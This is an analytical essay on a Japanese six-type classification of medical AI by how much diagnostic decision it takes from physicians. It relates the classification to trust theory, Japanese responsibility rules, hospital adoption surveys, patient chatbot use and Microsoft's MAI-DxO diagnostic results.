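Joshua Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is annoyed when it fails, but someone who trusts a friend to wake her can feel let down, because the friend owed her something. Software can't owe anyone anything, however reliable it is. Hatherley worries that trust between people in health care will decline if patients have to depend on AI for medical decisions.

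One could answer that Ema, Nagakura and Fujita meant only reliance when they wrote "trust". Much of the classification would still hold on that reading, since accuracy and interface design are about reliance anyway. But the reading fails for responsibility, because when something goes wrong, the patient needs someone who had a duty to treat her better.

Philip Nickel (2022) has a better reply in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*. On his account, a clinician trusts an AI application when she gives it discretion over a medical question she would otherwise have settled herself. The people who develop and provide the application exercise that discretion through it, and they take on obligations to clinicians by inviting them to rely on it, so Nickel doesn't need to claim that software has obligations.

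This account fits the types well, although Nickel didn't write it for them. Under Type B, the physician gives the software almost no discretion, because it can raise a doubt but she makes the decision. Under Type C, she lets it decide what deserves her attention. Under Type D, it effectively chooses the diagnosis, and under Types E and F, the patient rather than the physician hands over the decision. The account also fits the AED, which has discretion only over whether to give a shock. That may be why people accept it so easily.

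Nickel's reply gives physicians somebody to trust, but it helps patients less. In the final report, Fujita describes the view that health professionals remain necessary because they talk with the patient, earn her trust and take responsibility if something goes wrong. Under Type F, a company could take over the responsibility if the law required it to, but it is much less clear who would talk with the patient.

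## How the classification was used and how it fits medical AI in 2026

Almost all documented uses of the classification come from Ema, Nagakura and Fujita and the organisations connected to them. The three restated the paper twice as policy advice in February 2020, M3 announced it in March, and they presented their survey of physicians at a Japanese AI conference later that year. Keio's medical AI centre had co-hosted the seminars, and Keio University's *Medical AI Center* (2025) lists the conference paper as the centre's only major publication for fiscal 2019. Five more seminars took place between July 2019 and March 2020, including a Japanese-French philosophical dialogue on trust in medicine.

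In the 2021 final report on his research grant, Fujita hoped the types would help people track how physicians' views changed as medical AI changed. That would have required repeating the 2019 survey, which doesn't seem to have happened. He lists nine journal articles from the project, but most are about psychiatry or dementia, and none has the types in its title.

Other researchers have taken little notice of the classification. In April 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted one work citing the conference paper. Crossref misses much Japanese literature, so the true number is probably higher. But no ministry, regulator or medical society appears to have adopted the types.

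Two later Japanese projects could have used the six types but did not. In the Japan Medical Association's April 2026 report on clinical AI, Shimon Tashiro and Yusuke Inoue divide the field by task: writing records, supporting diagnosis and treatment, and helping physicians communicate with patients. Their scheme covers communication with patients, which the six types do not. But it puts double checks and first readings by software in the same category, although physicians rely on the software far more for a first reading.

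In the other project, a national survey for the health ministry, Kohei Takeshita and colleagues sorted products largely by equipment, such as endoscopes and CT scanners (*医療現場における医療 AI の導入状況の把握、及び導入に向けた課題の解決策の検討のための研究*, 2025). Sorting by equipment is a sensible way to ask a hospital what it owns, but it doesn't show who reads the images first.

### Whether the 2018 rule still stands

The rule that AI supports and the physician decides still seems to hold. The Japan Medical Association's committee met five times between February 2025 and March 2026 under the cardiologist Ryozo Nagai. It recommends that the physician bear final responsibility whether or not she uses AI. It also wants AI excluded from some decisions, such as whether to attempt resuscitation. The committee draws on a 2025 statement by the World Medical Association, which calls for a "physician in the loop" who reviews any AI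 output that affects care and keeps the authority to decide.

The association doesn't make law, but Inoue writes in the same report that he sees no notable move to revise the principle. Takeshita and colleagues also still used the 2018 notice as the reference on responsibility when they designed their questionnaire. In 2025 Japan passed a general law to promote AI, but it doesn't directly regulate the use of AI in medicine. The legal position that Ema, Nagakura and Fujita described in 2020 has therefore barely changed. Types A to C are allowed, Types E and F are not, and Type D is still open to argument.

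The Japan Medical Association's committee discussed a case that fits Type D, without using the name. A physician in a remote area has to treat a patient outside her field and consults a generative AI, which lets her do more than she could alone. She may sign a medical certificate for a diagnosis in which she played no real part. The committee asked who should be responsible if the treatment goes badly. One suggestion was that the law might eventually give some responsibility to an AI that had passed a set test, but the recommendations didn't include this.

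That seems workable only if a company or an insurer paid for the harm. Punishment deters people partly because they fear it. In *生成AIは医療現場でどこまで活用されているのか！？*, a talk at a PMDA symposium, Kazuma Kobayashi (2026), a researcher at Japan's National Cancer Center, questioned whether such fear could influence an AI's behaviour. The World Medical Association's approach looks more practical. The physician remains responsible for the diagnosis, but the association asks developers and authorities to share responsibility so that physicians aren't overburdened and there is no gap in responsibility.

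### What hospitals and clinics use

The most regular figures come from Japan's health-checkup society, which asks its members each year whether they have introduced AI. The table combines *2022 年 AI に関するアンケート*, published by 日本人間ドック学会, with *2024 年 AI に関するアンケート* and *2025 年 AI に関するアンケート*, both published by 日本人間ドック・予防医療学会.

| Year | Replies | Imaging AI introduced | Diagnostic AI introduced | Patients had already consulted generative AI |
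|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 404 | 11% | 7% | Not asked |
| 2024 | 366 | 27% | 9% | 12 of 348 respondents |
| 2025 | 355 | 27% | 8% | 47 of 355 respondents |

These samples are small. In 2025 the society wrote to 7,506 members and fewer than 5% replied, probably those most interested in AI. Physicians also fell from 62% of respondents in 2022 to 44% in 2025, so the jump in imaging AI may partly reflect who answered. The society's "diagnostic AI" includes report writing as well as diagnosis, so the 8% cannot be divided among the types.

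Takeshita and colleagues found much lower use among medical facilities in general. Their early 2024 survey of hospitals and clinics got 949 usable replies. Of the facilities with endoscopes that answered the question, 6.6% used software to detect or diagnose lesions. The figure was 4.9% for CT and 1.5% for eye imaging. The most common reason for not using AI was that the facility managed well enough without it. These figures are rough as well, because about 0.3% of those invited online replied, compared with 12.4% of those who received a paper form.

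Some hospitals reported using AI to double-check X-rays, which is Type B. Others used it to help trainees and inexperienced radiologists with CT scans, which is closer to Type D. A few respondents reported using ChatGPT to look up treatments for diseases outside their specialty. 0.4% of facilities used generative AI as an organisation, while 7.1% reported that individuals used it on their own judgement. So some physicians were already working in roughly the Type D way, without a product designed for it or a hospital policy to govern it.

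Insurance payment rules may limit Type D as much as the law does. One expert whom Takeshita and colleagues consulted understood the health ministry's position to be that insurance pays extra only if AI improves specialists' results. The expert thought it should also pay extra when AI raises other physicians to a specialist's level, since diagnostic software helps most there. If the expert is right about the ministry, the rule favours Types B and C over Type D.

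Masahiro Jinzaki, a radiologist and deputy director of Keio's hospital, is sceptical of Type C and Type D. In his chapter of the Japan Medical Association's report, he argues that non-specialists can't tell when image software is wrong, so they accept its false alarms and order unnecessary tests, while specialists, who can tell, have little need for help in their own field. His hospital limits image AI to tedious tasks, and even there use has stayed below half. He finds AI most valuable for cleaning up images, a Type A use that allows faster scans and lower doses of radiation.

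His argument gives too little weight to specialists' own misses, which are why many physicians in the 2019 survey wanted a double check. It is stronger against Type D, but whether it holds there depends on how many false alarms the software raises and whether the patient could have seen a specialist instead.

Generative AI seems to have reduced overwork more than image software has. Keiju General Hospital, on the rural Noto peninsula, uses it to draft discharge summaries that physicians must check and correct. After the hospital introduced the drafts, physicians' overtime fell from 45 hours a month to 18.5, according to the same report, although the hospital also credits redesigned work processes and other automation. Most of this paperwork falls outside the classification's six types.

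### A chatbot at home

Suppose a woman with sudden bad headaches describes them to a general-purpose chatbot at home, and it answers that migraine is the most likely cause. This use is close to Type F, but Type F assumes a system designed and legally approved to diagnose, and a general-purpose chatbot has no such approval.

Among the risks of generative AI in medicine, Kobayashi lists software answering questions outside its approved purpose, which may lead users to rely on it for uses nobody has checked. This is also a problem for Ema, Nagakura and Fujita's first recommendation, to agree on a system's purpose and use before designing it, because the user of a general-purpose chatbot chooses the purpose long after the company has finished the design.

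An expert consulted by Takeshita and colleagues thought patients might get help from ChatGPT with their own illnesses before physicians got AI support outside their specialties. In the classification's terms, something like Type F would become common before Type D, even though Type D keeps a physician involved and seems like a smaller change. The health-checkup society's figures fit this prediction. The number of respondents whose patients had already consulted generative AI roughly quadrupled in a year, though from a very low base.

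Not every such conversation is Type F. Kazuhiko Ohe, a medical informatics researcher who contributed to the Japan Medical Association's report, expects patients to rehearse the physician's questions before a visit and ask for explanations afterwards. When a patient asks what her diagnosis means, the physician has already made the diagnosis. Some products for patients also do not diagnose. Ada Health, one of Kobayashi's examples, assesses how urgent the symptoms are and suggests where to seek care. Like the heart-rhythm app on the Apple Watch, it falls between the types.

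A patient may also show her physician the chatbot's list of possible diseases. This puts the physician in the position of Type C or Type D, depending on how well the physician knows the field. The association's committee warned that long lists of this kind add to physicians' work and could expose them to a lawsuit if they wrongly rule out a disease on the list. The physician would then be responsible for dealing with software that she didn't choose and whose conversation with the patient she may never have seen.

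### MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO is a Microsoft system that diagnoses a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. In his March 2026 talk, Kobayashi cited an older Microsoft figure of 85% accuracy on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Microsoft published a newer study in *Science* that October. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of the study's simulated, very hard NEJM cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right in 80% and the physicians in 47%.

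The physicians in the newer study were generalists, so the result doesn't strictly meet the classification's accuracy requirement for Types C to F, which refers to physicians experienced in the field. But for Type D, the generalist is the more useful comparison, because she is the one who would otherwise make the diagnosis. By that standard MAI-DxO does very well. The hard cases also show a weakness in the requirement, which assumes that somebody already knows which field the patient's illness belongs to, when the physician is often still trying to find that out.

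The study compared software with physicians, whereas in Types B to D they work together. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Kobayashi cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on complex cases than those who didn't. But in the October 2026 study MAI-DxO was still wrong in 17% of the hard cases, and a physician who solves only 36% of them alone probably won't notice most of those errors. Her approval would satisfy the 2018 rule but wouldn't protect the patient very much.

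Types E and F raise further problems. Toshihiko Sato, who develops clinical software, points out in the Japan Medical Association's report that real patients often can't remember what drugs they take, and that AI may fill such gaps with something plausible. A simulation can supply clear answers to the software's questions. MAI-DxO also depends on tests, and patients can't do some of these, such as brain scans, at home. The system would therefore suit Type E better than Type F, because staff at a fixed place could do at least some of the tests.

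| Type | What the MAI-DxO result supports | What it leaves to law and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| C | High accuracy, though the comparison was with generalists | Time for specialists to check the output, and practice to keep their skills |
| D | Better diagnoses than a generalist would reach alone | Fair responsibility for a physician who can barely check, and payment |
| E | High accuracy if staff can supply complete information | Permission to diagnose without a physician, and liability |
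| F | Rather little, because the patient can't do most tests | The same permission and liability, and a route to tests and urgent care |

### One model, several types

In the paper's endoscopy example, the same software fell under two types, depending on how physicians used it. A general-purpose model can fall under all six without any change to the model or its accuracy. For the woman with headaches, it could turn her spoken answers into a record (Type A) or check a neurologist's diagnosis after he has written it down (Type B). It could suggest causes before the neurologist has formed a view (Type C), or do the same for a family doctor (Type D). It could also diagnose her at a pharmacy terminal (Type E) or on her phone (Type F).

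A hospital's choice of model therefore reveals almost nothing about the type. The hospital can still determine the type through the product it builds around the model. For example, it could hide the model's output until the neurologist has entered his own opinion. Type B requires this of the interface, and it works as well for a language model as for image software.

The boundary of Type A is harder to keep when software drafts clinical notes. In the Japan Medical Association's report, Tashiro argues that writing the original note is part of a physician's expertise, not mere clerical work. He could accept a physician who can't write a discharge summary unaided, but would find it hard to accept one who can't write a note. Software that drafts the note from a recording selects which of the patient's remarks to include. If it leaves out that a headache came on within seconds, it has already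 influenced the diagnosis, which Type A leaves to the physician.

A system can also change type without anyone deciding to change it. Ohe expects that electronic records will run AI automatically and show physicians warnings they didn't ask for. A neurologist who meant to read the scan first would then see the software's result before forming his own opinion, which would turn Type B into Type C. Sato wants hospitals to log who accepted or rejected each suggestion, and when. If the log also recorded when the physician entered his own opinion, a hospital could work out which type it had used in each case.
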